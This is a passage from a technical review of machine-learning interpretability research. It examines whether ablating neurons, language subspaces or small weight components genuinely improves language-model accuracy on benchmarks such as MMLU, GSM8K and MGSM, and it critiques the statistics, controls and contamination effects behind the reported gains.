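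Preferences for particular letters can have a similar effect on multiple-choice tests. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested an early Llama model with 30 billion parameters on 1,000 MMLU questions whose right answers were evenly divided among A, B, C and D. The model chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%. On the full test, moving every right answer to A raised accuracy from 53.1% to 68.2%, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%, although the model's knowledge was the same in each case.

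Zheng and colleagues treat the probability that a model answers with a letter as proportional to its prior probability for that letter multiplied by its score for the content of the option. Suppose the right option, D, has a score of 0.5 and a wrong option, A, has a score of 0.3, but the prior probabilities are 0.15 for D and 0.35 for A. The products are 0.075 and 0.105, so the model answers A. An ablation that made the prior probabilities equal would correct this answer, although D already had the higher score.

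Fixing such a preference doesn't always raise accuracy. When Zheng and colleagues removed the option letters and had GPT-3.5 write out its chosen option, the imbalance between positions fell by about four fifths, but its MMLU score went from 67.2% to 66.7%. The format explanation therefore needs its own test. On BoolQ, an experimenter could leave the neurons in place and add a fixed amount to the logit of "no", with the amount chosen on the same ten questions. If this raised accuracy as much as removing thousands of neurons, there would be little reason to think that the neurons carried a shortcut.

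Ali and colleagues did not identify any cue that the neurons respond to. They also tested each change only on the dataset that supplied the ten questions. This shows that the search did not merely fit those ten, but testing each change on other datasets would be more informative. If neurons chosen on MMLU were also harmful on a different exam with lettered options, but not on MMLU questions that ask for a written answer, the gain from removing them would probably come from the format. If removing them helped in both formats, a misleading cue in the questions would be more likely. There should also be some dataset on which removing a truly dataset-specific mechanism makes the model worse.

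### Multi-step reasoning

All of these tests require the model to answer immediately with a letter, a word or a short label. They give no evidence that removing the neurons would improve a multi-step solution, in which each step depends on what the model has already written.

The closest comparison comes from Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*. They measured how active each neuron was on mathematics problems and on two unrelated tasks, everyday conversation and questions about a passage:

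selectivity = (average on mathematics − average on other tasks) / standard deviation

They then removed the neurons with the lowest selectivity from every layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 94.5% to 93.3% when they removed 5% of the neurons, to 85.7% at 20%, and to 57.9% at 35%. Removing random neurons lowered accuracy more, and removing the 10% with the *highest* selectivity reduced it to zero.

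So neurons that seem to belong to other tasks were, on balance, slightly useful for mathematics. This is partly because selectivity measures a difference in activation, so a neuron that averages 0.5 on mathematics and 0.8 on conversation gets a low score even though it is quite active on mathematics.

This doesn't contradict the gains on short answers, because Siam and colleagues chose neurons by activity rather than influence, altered every layer, and did not search for a change that helped. But it does show damage that a one-word test would miss, since with 20% of the neurons removed, 27.5% of the model's outputs ended in endless repetition, usually after the model had given an answer.

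### Models that have seen the test

Zhu and colleagues studied benchmark contamination, which occurs when test questions get into a model's training data. A contaminated model can answer from memory, so its score overstates its ability. The memory is spurious because it isn't the skill being tested, but it produces right answers, so removing it should lower the score. Experimenters therefore can't use higher accuracy as a general sign that they have removed a spurious feature.

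A drop in score is not proof either, because almost any damage to a model would lower its score. Zhu and colleagues needed a change that lowers a contaminated model's score but barely affects a clean model's.

They made both kinds of model by training Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on 25,000 examples each. For the contaminated models, they mixed half of GSM8K's test questions, or paraphrases of them, into a set of general instructions. They trained the clean models on only the general instructions or other mathematics problems.

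The search for what they call *shortcut neurons* has two stages. The first compares a neuron's activation at the last token of each leaked question in a contaminated and a clean model:

difference = √(average of (contaminated activation − clean activation)²)

If a neuron's activations differ by 3 on one question and by 1 on another, its root-mean-square difference is √((9 + 1)/2), or about 2.2. A large difference shows only that training changed the neuron, so the second stage tests the neuron's effect.

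In that stage, the team replaces activations with those of the base model, the version from before this training. Because a solution runs to many tokens, they repeat the replacement at every step. The base model reads the text so far, the experimenter copies its activations for the chosen neurons into the model under test, and that model writes the next token. The team tests one group of 512 neighbouring neurons at a time in this way and gives each group a causal score:

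*C* = (drop in contaminated accuracy) + 1 − (drop in clean accuracy)

If replacing a group takes the contaminated model from 80% to 60% and the clean model from 21% to 20%, *C* is 0.20 + 1 − 0.01 = 1.19. If replacing a group lowers both by 20 points, *C* is 1, the same as for a group with no effect.

The team chose to replace about 5,000 neurons, which is 1.4% of the neurons in Llama 2 and 1.1% of those in Mistral. This lowered a contaminated model's performance to roughly that of a clean one. Replacing 20,000 neurons began to harm both models.

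### How far the scores fall

The table gives accuracy on the half of GSM8K's test set that the team leaked, before and after replacing the neurons.

| Extra training | Llama 2, before | After | Mistral, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 18.5% | 18.5% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Test questions, once | 40.5% | 27.0% | 58.5% | 42.0% |
| Test questions, five times | 80.0% | 30.2% | 88.7% | 45.6% |
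| Paraphrased test questions, five times | 46.5% | 26.8% | 56.1% | 43.3% |
| General instructions only | 20.2% | 21.5% | 42.5% | 43.0% |
| MATH, another problem set | 19.5% | 19.0% | 39.5% | 38.2% |
| GSM8K's own training set | 35.0% | 28.5% | 49.6% | 45.3% |

The contaminated models lose most of their advantage, while the models trained on general instructions or MATH change by at most 1.3 points. The same neurons also worked for models contaminated with different tests. A Llama 2 model trained five times on questions from MAWPS, another set of word problems, fell from 83.2% to 38.5%, compared with 29.1% for the base model. Ali and colleagues did not test this kind of transfer between datasets.

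However, the clean models in the fifth and sixth rows are a weak comparison. Training had barely changed their GSM8K scores, so replacing their activations with the base model's could remove almost no new skill.

The last row shows the effect on models that had learned from a training set, which is a normal way to prepare for a test. This training had raised Llama 2's accuracy by 16.5 points, and replacing the neurons removed 6.5 of them, about 39% of the gain. Mistral lost 45% of its gain, while the contaminated models lost between 61% and 89% of theirs. The intervention therefore damages memorized answers more than ordinary learning, but it damages both.

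Zhu and colleagues argue that the models trained on GSM8K's training set had gained an unfair advantage by learning the test's format. Some of the evidence is consistent with this. After the replacement, the Llama 2 model with this training rose from 39.9% to 45.2% on MAWPS, which a loss of general arithmetic skill would not explain. But the training had also improved its score on OpenMathInstruct-2, a separate collection of problems, to 24.6% from the base model's 16.7%, so it had probably learned at least some real skill.

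The team also replaced random neurons as a control, but most of these will have changed less during training than the chosen 5,000. Neurons that had changed as much would be a better comparison.

### Agreement with trusted tests

If the lower scores are closer to the models' real ability, they should agree with scores on tests the models have not seen. In the experiments with deliberately trained models, the corrected scores had a rank correlation of 0.97 with scores on OpenMathInstruct-2, where 1 means both rank the models identically.

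Zhu and colleagues then compared the GSM8K scores of 19 publicly available models with their scores on the mathematics part of MixEval, a test designed to resemble real users' questions. They report a correlation above 0.95, but the published scores already have a rank correlation of about 0.92 with MixEval before any replacement.

One model, llamaRAGdrama, accounts for the difference. It scored 45.2% on GSM8K but 15.5% on MixEval, and replacing the neurons reduced its GSM8K score to 21.7%. Without this model, the correlation is 0.96 both before and after the replacement. The method seems to have corrected one badly inflated score. It did not improve the ranking of the other 18 models, but it reduced the average gap between their GSM8K and MixEval scores from 5.0 points to 3.1.

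### A less favourable test by a rival team

In *When Benchmarks Leak*, Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026) tested the method on newer models and other benchmarks, where it performed much worse. They leaked questions from either MMLU or TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and compared each corrected score with that of a clean model. The table gives accuracy on questions that the contaminated models had seen three times.

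| Model and test | Clean model | Contaminated | After replacing neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, MMLU | 67.0% | 90.5% | 41.6% |
| Llama 3, MMLU | 57.6% | 92.1% | 69.0% |
| Mistral, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 97.6% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3, TruthfulQA | 47.4% | 98.6% | 81.8% |

The replacement removed all the inflation for Qwen2.5 and lowered its accuracy by another 25 points, but for Llama 3 on TruthfulQA it left most of the inflation. On whichever of the two tests the team had not leaked, accuracy changed by 5.7 to 25.6 points, which they count as lost ability.

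Chai and colleagues were promoting a competing method, which makes small changes to the input vectors so that a contaminated model behaves more like its base model. They may have tuned Zhu and colleagues' method less thoroughly than its creators did. Still, the size of the failures suggests that, outside the original experiments, it is difficult to find neurons that affect memorized answers and little else.

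Changing the numbers in leaked questions would give a clearer test of memorization. A model that relies on memory should then tend to give the old, now wrong answer. Replacing neurons that carry the memory should lower accuracy on the original questions and raise it on the altered ones, whereas general damage to the model would lower both.

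## Language-specific activity in multilingual reasoning

A word problem has the same numerical answer in Thai and English. A model's internal activity that marks the problem's language is therefore irrelevant to the answer, although the model needs it to reply in the right language. *When Less Language is More* (Zhao, Guo et al., 2025) proposed that this activity interferes with reasoning. If so, weakening it should help models apply skills they learned mainly in English to problems in other languages. The idea comes partly from brain studies, which found that the areas people use for language are mostly inactive while they reason.

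### Finding the language-specific subspace

Zhao and colleagues used 7,500 competition mathematics problems in English and machine translations of them into ten other languages. For each language and layer, they averaged the residual stream at the last token of the problem across all problems. They then used singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to split each layer's eleven averages into a single vector that all the languages share and a *language-specific subspace* of at most ten directions along which they differ.

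Suppose there are only two languages and two dimensions, and the average is (4, 1) for English and (4, 3) for Thai. The shared vector is then (4, 0), and the subspace is the direction (0, 1), along which English has 1 unit and Thai has 3.

To weaken the language signal, the team changes the residual stream *h* while the model reads the prompt:

*h*′ = *h* − λ*UU*ᵀ*h*

The columns of *U* are the directions of the subspace, and λ is the fraction to remove. With λ = 0.5, the Thai average becomes (4, 1.5) and the English average becomes (4, 0.5), which halves the distance between them. With λ = 1, both become (4, 0). A negative λ strengthens the signal. The main experiments used values from 0 to 0.4 in the middle layers and from −0.4 to 0 in the upper layers, to help the model reply in the right language. Unlike SWEET, the method does not change the model's weights.

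In plots of real activations, the projection moved other languages towards English, while English barely moved. Chinese also moved towards English in Qwen-2.5-7B, although the model's training data included a lot of Chinese.

### Gains on three tests

The team tested ten open models. MGSM contains 250 school word problems from GSM8K, each in eleven languages. In XWinograd, the model chooses which of two options fits a gap in a sentence, and M-MMLU is a machine-translated version of MMLU. The table gives accuracy averaged over languages for five of the models.

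| Model | MGSM | XWinograd | M-MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 69.8% → 70.8% | 68.1% → 74.0% | 61.3% → 63.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B | 44.7% → 48.2% | 63.9% → 65.5% | 48.5% → 52.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.6% → 80.0% | 83.1% → 84.8% | 71.2% → 71.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.2% → 85.4% | 85.1% → 88.0% | 73.9% → 76.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 83.3% → 84.6% | 86.8% → 88.2% | 76.3% → 79.1% |

All ten models improved on all three tests. The gains on MGSM ranged from 0.5 to 3.5 points and averaged 1.7.

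Zhao and colleagues also report a negative correlation between the language signal and accuracy, which they found by varying λ. Accuracy on MGSM rose as they removed more of the signal and fell as they amplified it, most steeply in QwQ-32B. This shows how the models respond to the intervention, but not whether they do worse on problems where the signal is naturally stronger. Amplifying an unrelated direction might also lower accuracy.

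The effect also depends on the layer where the ablation starts. For most lower and middle layers, the ablation raised accuracy and changed the output language little. Starting it in the upper layers made both the reasoning and the final answer shift away from the problem's language.

The team then compared the ablation with further training of Qwen-2.5-3B. Accuracy on MGSM was 55.8% for the original model, 59.0% with the ablation and 60.3% after reinforcement learning on translated mathematics problems. Supervised training on worked solutions lowered it to 49.1%, but this figure is doubtful. The supervised model's scores in all eleven languages are multiples of 10%, whereas a score on the full 250 problems per language could be any multiple of 0.4%, so the team may have tested this model on as few as ten problems per language.

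### How large are the gains?

A gain of one point on MGSM is small compared with the random error. With 250 problems in 11 languages, there are 2,750 answers. If they are independent and about 70% are right, the standard error of one run is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 2,750) ≈ 0.0087, or 0.87 points

The standard error of the difference between two independent runs is 0.87 × √2, or about 1.2 points. Qwen-2.5-7B's gain of 0.94 points, or 26 more correct answers, is about three quarters of a standard error. The Llama model's gain of 3.5 points, or 96 more correct answers, is about 2.6 standard errors.

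The two runs aren't independent, because the model answers the same problems with and without the ablation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing the differences question by question, which usually gives a smaller standard error. For example, if the ablation corrected 151 of Qwen's answers and spoiled 125, the standard error would be about 0.6 points. But the eleven versions of each problem are translations of one another, so an ablation that helps in Spanish will often help in French too. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives a correction for related questions, which would increase the standard error. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many answers changed, so readers can't calculate it exactly.

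Repeated runs suggest that the noise is substantial. *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) ran the reasoning model GLM-Z1-9B twice on nine of the languages, without ablation and with different random seeds. The share of answers that were both right and in the problem's language was 70.4% in one run and 73.8% in the other. In the original experiments, the ablation had raised this model's accuracy by only 1.5 points.

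A bigger concern is that Zhao and colleagues searched over values of λ for the best results, and don't mention using separate problems for the search. The code they released chooses a pair of values for each language by maximizing

2 × (gain in accuracy) + (gain in share of replies in the problem's language)

Punglia and colleagues, who inspected the code, could not confirm that this version produced the published numbers.

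Such a search can produce apparent gains by chance. Suppose that no setting had any real effect, but each changed a random 10% of the answers. The apparent gain for one language would have a standard error of √(0.1/250), or 2 points, and the best of ten unrelated settings would gain about 3 points on average. Similar settings tend to produce similar answers, so the real bias would be smaller, but a bias of one point would be enough to explain Qwen's result. The improvement in all ten models is also less impressive, because the search would rarely select a setting that made a model worse.

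The XWinograd result is harder to attribute to random error alone. Judging by the scores, the test had 83 questions in French and 200 in each of the other four languages. With these question counts, Qwen-2.5-7B's gain of 5.9 points is about 2.6 standard errors if the runs are treated as independent, though the search over settings inflates this gain as well.

### Do the models just switch to English?

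Ablation might help by moving a problem into the model's strongest language. Zhao and colleagues checked for this by measuring *language fidelity*, the share of responses in the problem's language.

In the main MGSM results, fidelity hardly fell for any model, and for Qwen-2.5-7B it rose from 79.8% to 84.4%. The reported gains therefore didn't come with a general switch to English. However, the three Qwen3 models had a fidelity of only about 27% even before the ablation, roughly what they would get by replying in the problem's language for only three of the eleven languages.

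As the team ablated more of the signal, models increasingly replied in English. On Thai problems, QwQ-32B's accuracy rose by more than ten points while its fidelity to Thai fell from 90% to below 40%. The switch to English could easily explain part of this gain. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) found large differences in accuracy between English and other languages when models reasoned in the language of the question, and smaller ones when they always reasoned in English.

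But switching to English can't explain gains on questions that are already in English. Qwen-2.5-7B's score on the English part of XWinograd rose from 73.0% to 78.0%, nearly as much as its average score across all five languages rose, and English scores rose in almost every other model. Either the language signal interferes with reasoning in English too, or much of the improvement is unrelated to language.

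### Scoring the answer and the language together

Accuracy and fidelity can both rise while fewer responses are both correct and in the problem's language. Punglia and colleagues therefore measured *joint accuracy*, the share of responses that meet both conditions. They tried 37 versions of the ablation on Qwen2.5-7B, each with the same settings for all languages. The table shows the versions with the highest accuracy and the highest joint accuracy on MGSM.

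| Ablation | Accuracy | Fidelity | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 99.8% | 62.6% |
| Ten directions, half the standard strength | 65.8% | 80.6% | 53.8% |
| One direction, standard strength | 64.5% | 99.3% | 64.2% |

Twelve versions raised accuracy, but only three raised joint accuracy. The largest gain in joint accuracy was 1.6 points. This result also needs testing on new problems, because Punglia and colleagues selected it on the same problems they used to measure it.

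A limit of 512 tokens per response complicates these results. Without any ablation, 78.8% of Telugu responses and 36.8% of Bengali ones reached the limit. Switching to English could raise accuracy simply because the same solution takes fewer tokens in English.

The team also changed the language of part of the prompt without altering the model's activations. They kept each problem in its original language but wrote the eight worked examples before it and the answer cue in English or Chinese. Averaged over nine other languages, using English raised Qwen2.5's accuracy by 1.8 points and lowered fidelity by 64.7, while using Chinese raised accuracy by 3.4 points and lowered fidelity by 95.5.

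These gains are at least as large as the 0.94 points from the original ablation, so a better score doesn't show that an intervention removed interference. However, fidelity rose in the original experiment, so a switch in reply language is a poor explanation for that gain. Punglia and colleagues accept that they can't reinterpret the earlier results because their test conditions were different.

The shift might instead happen inside the model. When the team translated the problem into English as well, Qwen2.5's accuracy rose by 27 points, so most of its difficulty with these languages seems to come from the question rather than from writing the solution. Some of the difference may come from bad translations, since *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) found that translation errors skew MGSM results. But if a Thai question is harder for the model to interpret than its English version, making the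 model's internal activity more like its activity on the English version could improve the answer even if the reply stays in Thai.

This would count as helping the model translate rather than removing a distraction. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) supports the idea that such translation matters. It identifies neurons that move inputs from different languages into a shared representation of meaning, and reports that disabling them harms the model's answers.

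### Language information survives the projection

Punglia and colleagues also tested whether the projection removes language information. They trained a probe to identify the language from the residual stream, then removed ten language-specific directions completely. In layer 18 of Qwen2.5, the probe's accuracy fell from 100% to 35.7%, but a new probe trained after the removal was again 100% accurate. Across four models, new probes were at least 99.7% accurate in every condition. The projection weakens one part of the language signal but leaves enough elsewhere to identify the language almost perfectly, so the method doesn't fully separate language from reasoning. It could still help if the model doesn't use the remaining information.

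Neither team reports accuracy after removing a random subspace of the same size. Punglia and colleagues used random directions only in the probe experiments, where removing ten left the original probe at 100% accuracy. Random directions would be a weak control anyway, as with SWEET. In layer 18, ten random directions captured 0.3% of the difference between translations of the same problem, compared with 43.1% for the language-specific subspace.

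A better control is available in the same experiments. Without using language labels, the team found the ten directions along which the model's activity varied most. Removing these lowered the original probe's accuracy to 36.4%, almost the same accuracy as after removing the language-specific directions. If removing them also raised accuracy on MGSM after an equally thorough search for the best λ, there would be little reason to attribute the gains to language.

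### Separate neurons for language and reasoning

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether language is separate from reasoning, using 46 tasks that covered language and formal, physical and social reasoning. The language tasks tested English word meaning and grammar, such as choosing "are" after "the keys".

Each task consisted of pairs of similar prompts with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The researchers used attribution patching to find the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for each task (about 1,300 to 2,500 per model). They then replaced these neurons' activations with those from the other prompt in the pair while the model worked on a different task.

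In six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, replacing the neurons for a language task lowered accuracy on other language tasks by an average of 20.4 points, but lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks by less than 0.5 points. Replacing the neurons for a formal reasoning task lowered accuracy on other formal tasks by an average of 32.0 points and on the remaining kinds of task by 3.0 points.

This replacement method could exaggerate the separation. A grammar neuron probably has nearly the same activation on 86 + 15 as on 86 + 16, so swapping the two values would change little even if the neuron mattered for addition. Han and colleagues therefore repeated the test on Qwen2.5-32B with mean and zero ablation. The table gives the accuracy loss in points.

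| Method | Language neurons: language tasks | Language neurons: other tasks | Formal neurons: formal tasks | Formal neurons: other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 19.6 | 0.4 | 32.9 | 2.7 |
| Mean ablation | 6.2 | 0.6 | 8.0 | 0.6 |
| Zero ablation | 8.5 | 0.7 | 6.2 | 0.7 |

The separation remains, although the losses within each kind of task are much smaller. It also weakens as the set of neurons grows. When the researchers replaced the top 5% of neurons in the same model, accuracy fell by 43.0 points on tasks of the same kind and by 16.6 points on other tasks.

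These results support the claim that models use largely different neurons for language and reasoning. They give no evidence that the language neurons interfere with reasoning, since removing them made reasoning slightly worse. But the grammar neurons may not be the ones that mark a problem as Thai or English. The researchers also looked for important neurons using only problems that the model had answered correctly. If they used the same problems for the ablations, the ablations could not have corrected any wrong answers.

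## Weight components that favour common words

Most of the interventions so far began with an idea of what was misleading the model, such as Bible verses, an added sentence or the language of the question. In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) used LASER (layer-selective rank reduction) to delete most of a single weight matrix from a trained model, without choosing the deleted part for what it represents. The model often answered more questions correctly afterwards. This is a problem for experiments on labelled features, because accuracy can also rise after researchers remove something they have no label for.

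### Splitting a matrix into components

A weight matrix turns one vector into another. Singular value decomposition rewrites the matrix as a sum of simpler matrices, called components:

*W* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each component takes the part of its input that lies along one direction, *v*, multiplies it by the singular value, σ, and outputs the result along another direction, *u*. The components are ordered from the largest σ to the smallest, and LASER keeps only the first few.

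Suppose that a matrix takes two numbers and produces scores for the words "Spain" and "the".

| | Full matrix | Large component (σ = 10) | Small component (σ = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row for "Spain" | (8, −3) | (8, 0) | (0, −3) |
| Row for "the" | (6, 4) | (6, 0) | (0, 4) |
| Scores for the input (1, 1) | Spain 5, the 10 | Spain 8, the 6 | Spain −3, the 4 |

The full matrix makes "the" win by 5, while the large component alone makes "Spain" win by 2. Deleting the small component would change nothing for the input (1, 0).

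The number of components in a matrix is its rank. Keeping only the largest components gives the closest possible matrix to the original at that lower rank, but a small component can still matter a lot if the model's inputs often point along it.

### Results on three models

Sharma and colleagues tested RoBERTa (a small model that fills in blanks), GPT-J (an open model with 6 billion parameters) and Llama 2 7B. For each model and test, they tried truncating either of the two feed-forward matrices in every layer, by various amounts. They used 20% of the questions to choose the best option and measured accuracy on the other 80%, so the gains don't just reflect lucky choices.

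| Test | Task | RoBERTa | GPT-J | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | Recall a fact | 17.3% → 19.3% | 13.1% → 24.0% | 35.6% → 37.6% |
| WikidataQA | Recall a fact | 28.0% → 30.7% | 51.8% → 65.9% | 59.5% → 62.0% |
| HotPotQA | Combine several facts | 6.1% → 6.7% | 19.6% → 19.5% | 16.5% → 17.2% |
| FEVER | Judge a claim true or false | 50.0% → 52.3% | 50.2% → 56.2% | 59.3% → 64.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Judge an answer true or false | 56.2% → 56.2% | 54.9% → 55.6% | 50.5% → 56.2% |
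| Bios Gender | Infer gender from a biography | 87.5% → 93.7% | 70.9% → 97.5% | 75.5% → 88.4% |
| Bios Profession | Infer profession from a biography | 64.5% → 72.5% | 75.6% → 82.1% | 85.0% → 86.7% |
| Epistemic reasoning | Judge whether one belief follows from another | 37.1% → 41.8% | 37.1% → 38.3% | 44.8% → 63.4% |

In six of the eight tests, the best edit to GPT-J deleted all but 1% of a matrix's components, leaving about 40 out of 4,096. Deleting components helped mostly in the later feed-forward layers, hurt performance in the early ones and made little difference in attention layers. The best layer to edit varied by task. For GPT-J, it was the last of 28 layers on CounterFact but the fifteenth on Bios Gender.

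Most of these tests require only one fact or one label, although the paper's subtitle claims better reasoning. HotPotQA is the closest to multi-step reasoning, and no model's accuracy on it changed by more than 0.7 points.

### Gains from switching labels

Some of the scores seem to come from models giving the same answer to every question. RoBERTa and GPT-J both score 37.1% before truncation on epistemic reasoning, where the only possible answers are "entailment" and "non-entailment". Two such different models would be unlikely to get the same score unless both nearly always chose the same label. A model that always chose the other label would score 62.9%, which is close to Llama 2's 63.4% after truncation.

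A follow-up makes this explanation more likely. In *Compress to Impress*, Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues (2025) split each matrix into blocks of rows and truncated each block separately. Their largest improvement over LASER, 24.6 points, came from GPT-J on this same test, where its accuracy rose from 38.3% to exactly 62.9%. This result accounts for 85% of their method's average advantage over LASER on GPT-J. They attribute it to having more truncations to choose from, but the scores are what one would expect if the model had switched from always giving one label to always giving the other. Counting how often it gave each label would show whether it did.

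Label switching can't explain the gains on CounterFact or WikidataQA, where the answers are open-ended.

### What the removed components produce

Sharma and colleagues looked at CounterFact questions that GPT-J got right only after truncation. Before truncation, it had mostly answered them with common words such as "a", "the" and "of". To see what the deleted components contributed, the researchers reversed LASER, keeping the small components and deleting the large ones. The model then produced either common words or wrong answers of the right type, such as the wrong language for a question about someone's mother tongue.

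*The Truth Is in There* suggests that the large and small weight components favour different answers, and that this conflict leads the model to output a common word. The paper also reports a search of GPT-J's training data for texts that mention both the subject and the answer of each question. The questions that truncation corrected were mostly about facts that rarely appear in that data, so the paper describes LASER as removing noise that hides weakly learned facts.

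The scoring exaggerates how much the model had to recover. On CounterFact, GPT-J could produce only one token, so "the" counted as wrong even if the right answer would have come a few words later. Llama 2 could write up to ten tokens and gained only 2 points. The one-token limit does not fully explain GPT-J's gains, because it still gained 14 points on WikidataQA, where it could write up to ten tokens.

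### Common words against context

In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) propose that the common words come from feed-forward layers, which tend to learn which words usually follow which, such as "the" after "in". Attention layers tend to learn how to use the rest of the context. Truncating a feed-forward matrix weakens the model's tendency to predict "the", so the context has more influence on the answer.

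Chen and colleagues illustrate this with Pythia-1B, a small open model, and the prompt "Madrid is located in". Truncation lowered the probability of "the" from 49.9% to 2.7% and raised that of "Spain" from 7.9% to 30.0%. But the full model also named the right country, though the wrong region, when it continued the sentence with "the north of Spain". They acknowledge that a better prompt, ending in "the country of", produces "Spain" without any change to the model.

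To study how the two tendencies arise, they trained a two-layer transformer on an artificial task. It has 65 ordinary tokens and a noise token, which plays the part of "the". One ordinary token is the trigger, and each sequence has its own randomly chosen target. After every trigger comes either the target or the noise token, with equal probability. If Q is the trigger, K the target and # the noise token, a sequence might contain

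Q K … Q # … Q K … Q

and the model must predict what follows the last Q. It can find K only by looking back, because the target changes from sequence to sequence. It can predict # from Q alone.

The trained model gave the noise token a probability of about 50%, in line with its training data. Removing the second feed-forward layer raised the probability of the target to about 98%. Removing the first feed-forward layer instead made the model predict noise most of the time, so the improvement depends on which layer is removed. The second attention layer had learned to attend to places where the target followed the trigger and not to places where noise did.

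The model learned to predict noise within its first few training steps and the target only later. Chen and colleagues explain this order with a simplified model that has one feed-forward and one attention layer. If η is the learning rate, α the share of noise and *N* the number of ordinary tokens, the first training step raises the preference for noise by roughly

feed-forward layer: ηα  attention layer: ηα / *N*

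Every sequence ends with the trigger, so every example strengthens the same link from trigger to noise in the feed-forward layer. An untrained attention layer averages over the whole sequence, which dilutes the trigger. With 65 ordinary tokens, the feed-forward layer learns the link about 65 times as fast as the attention layer does.

They also prove that noise can end up in the *small* components of a matrix. Their proof covers two inputs, A and B, each of which should produce itself but sometimes produces noise. For illustration, suppose that input A leads to these scores:

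| | Output A | Output B | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full matrix | 2 | −4 | 2 |
| Large component | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Small component | −1 | −1 | 2 |

For input B, the large component's scores for A and B swap, so this component distinguishes the inputs. The small component's scores stay the same, so it adds noise regardless of the input. Deleting the small component changes a tie between A and noise into a lead of 3 for A, making A about 20 times as likely as noise. The proof applies to a model without feed-forward layers, so it only suggests why LASER works on feed-forward matrices.

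The artificial task also shows how much the results depend on the choice of test. During training, noise followed half of the triggers, so the full model's predictions were accurate. The truncated model did better only because the researchers tested it on sequences without noise. Similarly, "the" is a good word to write after "Madrid is located in" unless the test accepts only the name of a country.

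### What this means for named features

Sharma and colleagues improved GPT-J's accuracy on CounterFact by deleting nearly all the components of the last layer's input matrix. Suppose a researcher instead labels the neurons in that layer, removes those related to geography, and also finds that accuracy rises. The removal might have helped by eliminating irrelevant information about places, or only because it weakened the layer's push towards "the".

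The choice of components may not matter much. Sharma and colleagues obtained a similar improvement on CounterFact by setting the smallest individual weights in late feed-forward layers to zero, without decomposing the matrix. They also found that removing a layer completely could work better than leaving it intact, though not as well as truncating it.

So a gain after an ablation does not show that the named concept caused the errors. One version of this concern is that general distraction affects the comparison of 9.8 with 9.11. Random ablations don't fully address the concern, because LASER searches for a deletion that helps. A labelled ablation should therefore have to do better than the best unlabelled deletion from an equally long search.

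### Newer models and longer solutions

Chen and colleagues also applied LASER to GSM8K, where the model has to write out a solution in several steps. They truncated one late feed-forward matrix to 2% of its rank in Microsoft's Phi-3 and in two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows accuracy with different numbers of worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
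|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0% → 66.1% | 72.2% → 74.4% | 78.2% → 77.0% | 82.7% → 82.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 44.7% → 46.1% | 50.0% → 50.7% | 57.6% → 55.9% | 56.0% → 53.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 72.6% → 73.6% | 74.7% → 75.6% | 78.5% → 77.7% | 79.7% → 77.0% |

Truncation helped all three models when the prompt had one or two examples and hurt all three when it had four or eight. Each model scored best without truncation. The only large gain was Phi-3's with one example (10.1 points), and adding a second example instead raised its accuracy by more (16.2 points).

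Chen and colleagues suggest that truncation may remove spurious word associations. Another possibility is that it partly makes up for a prompt that doesn't show the model clearly enough how to answer, which would explain why the benefit disappears as examples are added. Sreeram and colleagues take a similar view of LASER's original gains. They found that 100 questions were usually enough to choose a good truncation, which they attribute to the edit adapting the model to the format of the questions and answers.

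Their own tests were still on GPT-J and RoBERTa, and their method for finding the right matrix appears to have a flaw. They calculate how the model's loss, a measure of its error, changes with each singular value, and treat a negative gradient as a reason to delete the component. But a negative gradient normally means that the loss falls as the component grows. Either the paper misstates the sign or the rule selects the wrong matrices. Limiting the search to the rule's five highest-ranked matrices reduced GPT-J's average gain from 8.2 points to 5.7.

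Other research gives reasons to doubt that small components are mostly noise. In *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024), Staats, Thamm and Rosenow compared the singular values in BERT, Pythia and Llama 3.1 8B with those of random matrices. In several feed-forward matrices, the smallest values fell outside the range expected by chance, and their components lined up with directions in the models' activity. Removing small components did the most damage after fine-tuning on a particular task. Truncating many matrices at once is also harmful. In *Low-Rank Compression of Language Models via Differentiable Rank Selection* (2025), the best of four methods for shrinking Llama 3 8B by 10% still lowered its MMLU score from 62.1% to 49.7%.

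The clearest evidence on different kinds of reasoning comes from a related edit in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025), which ranked weight components by curvature instead of size. Curvature measures how sharply the model's average loss rises when a component changes, so components that only a few texts depend on rank low. The team removed low-curvature components from three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model, and compared the edited model's scores with the original's.

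| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions about a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

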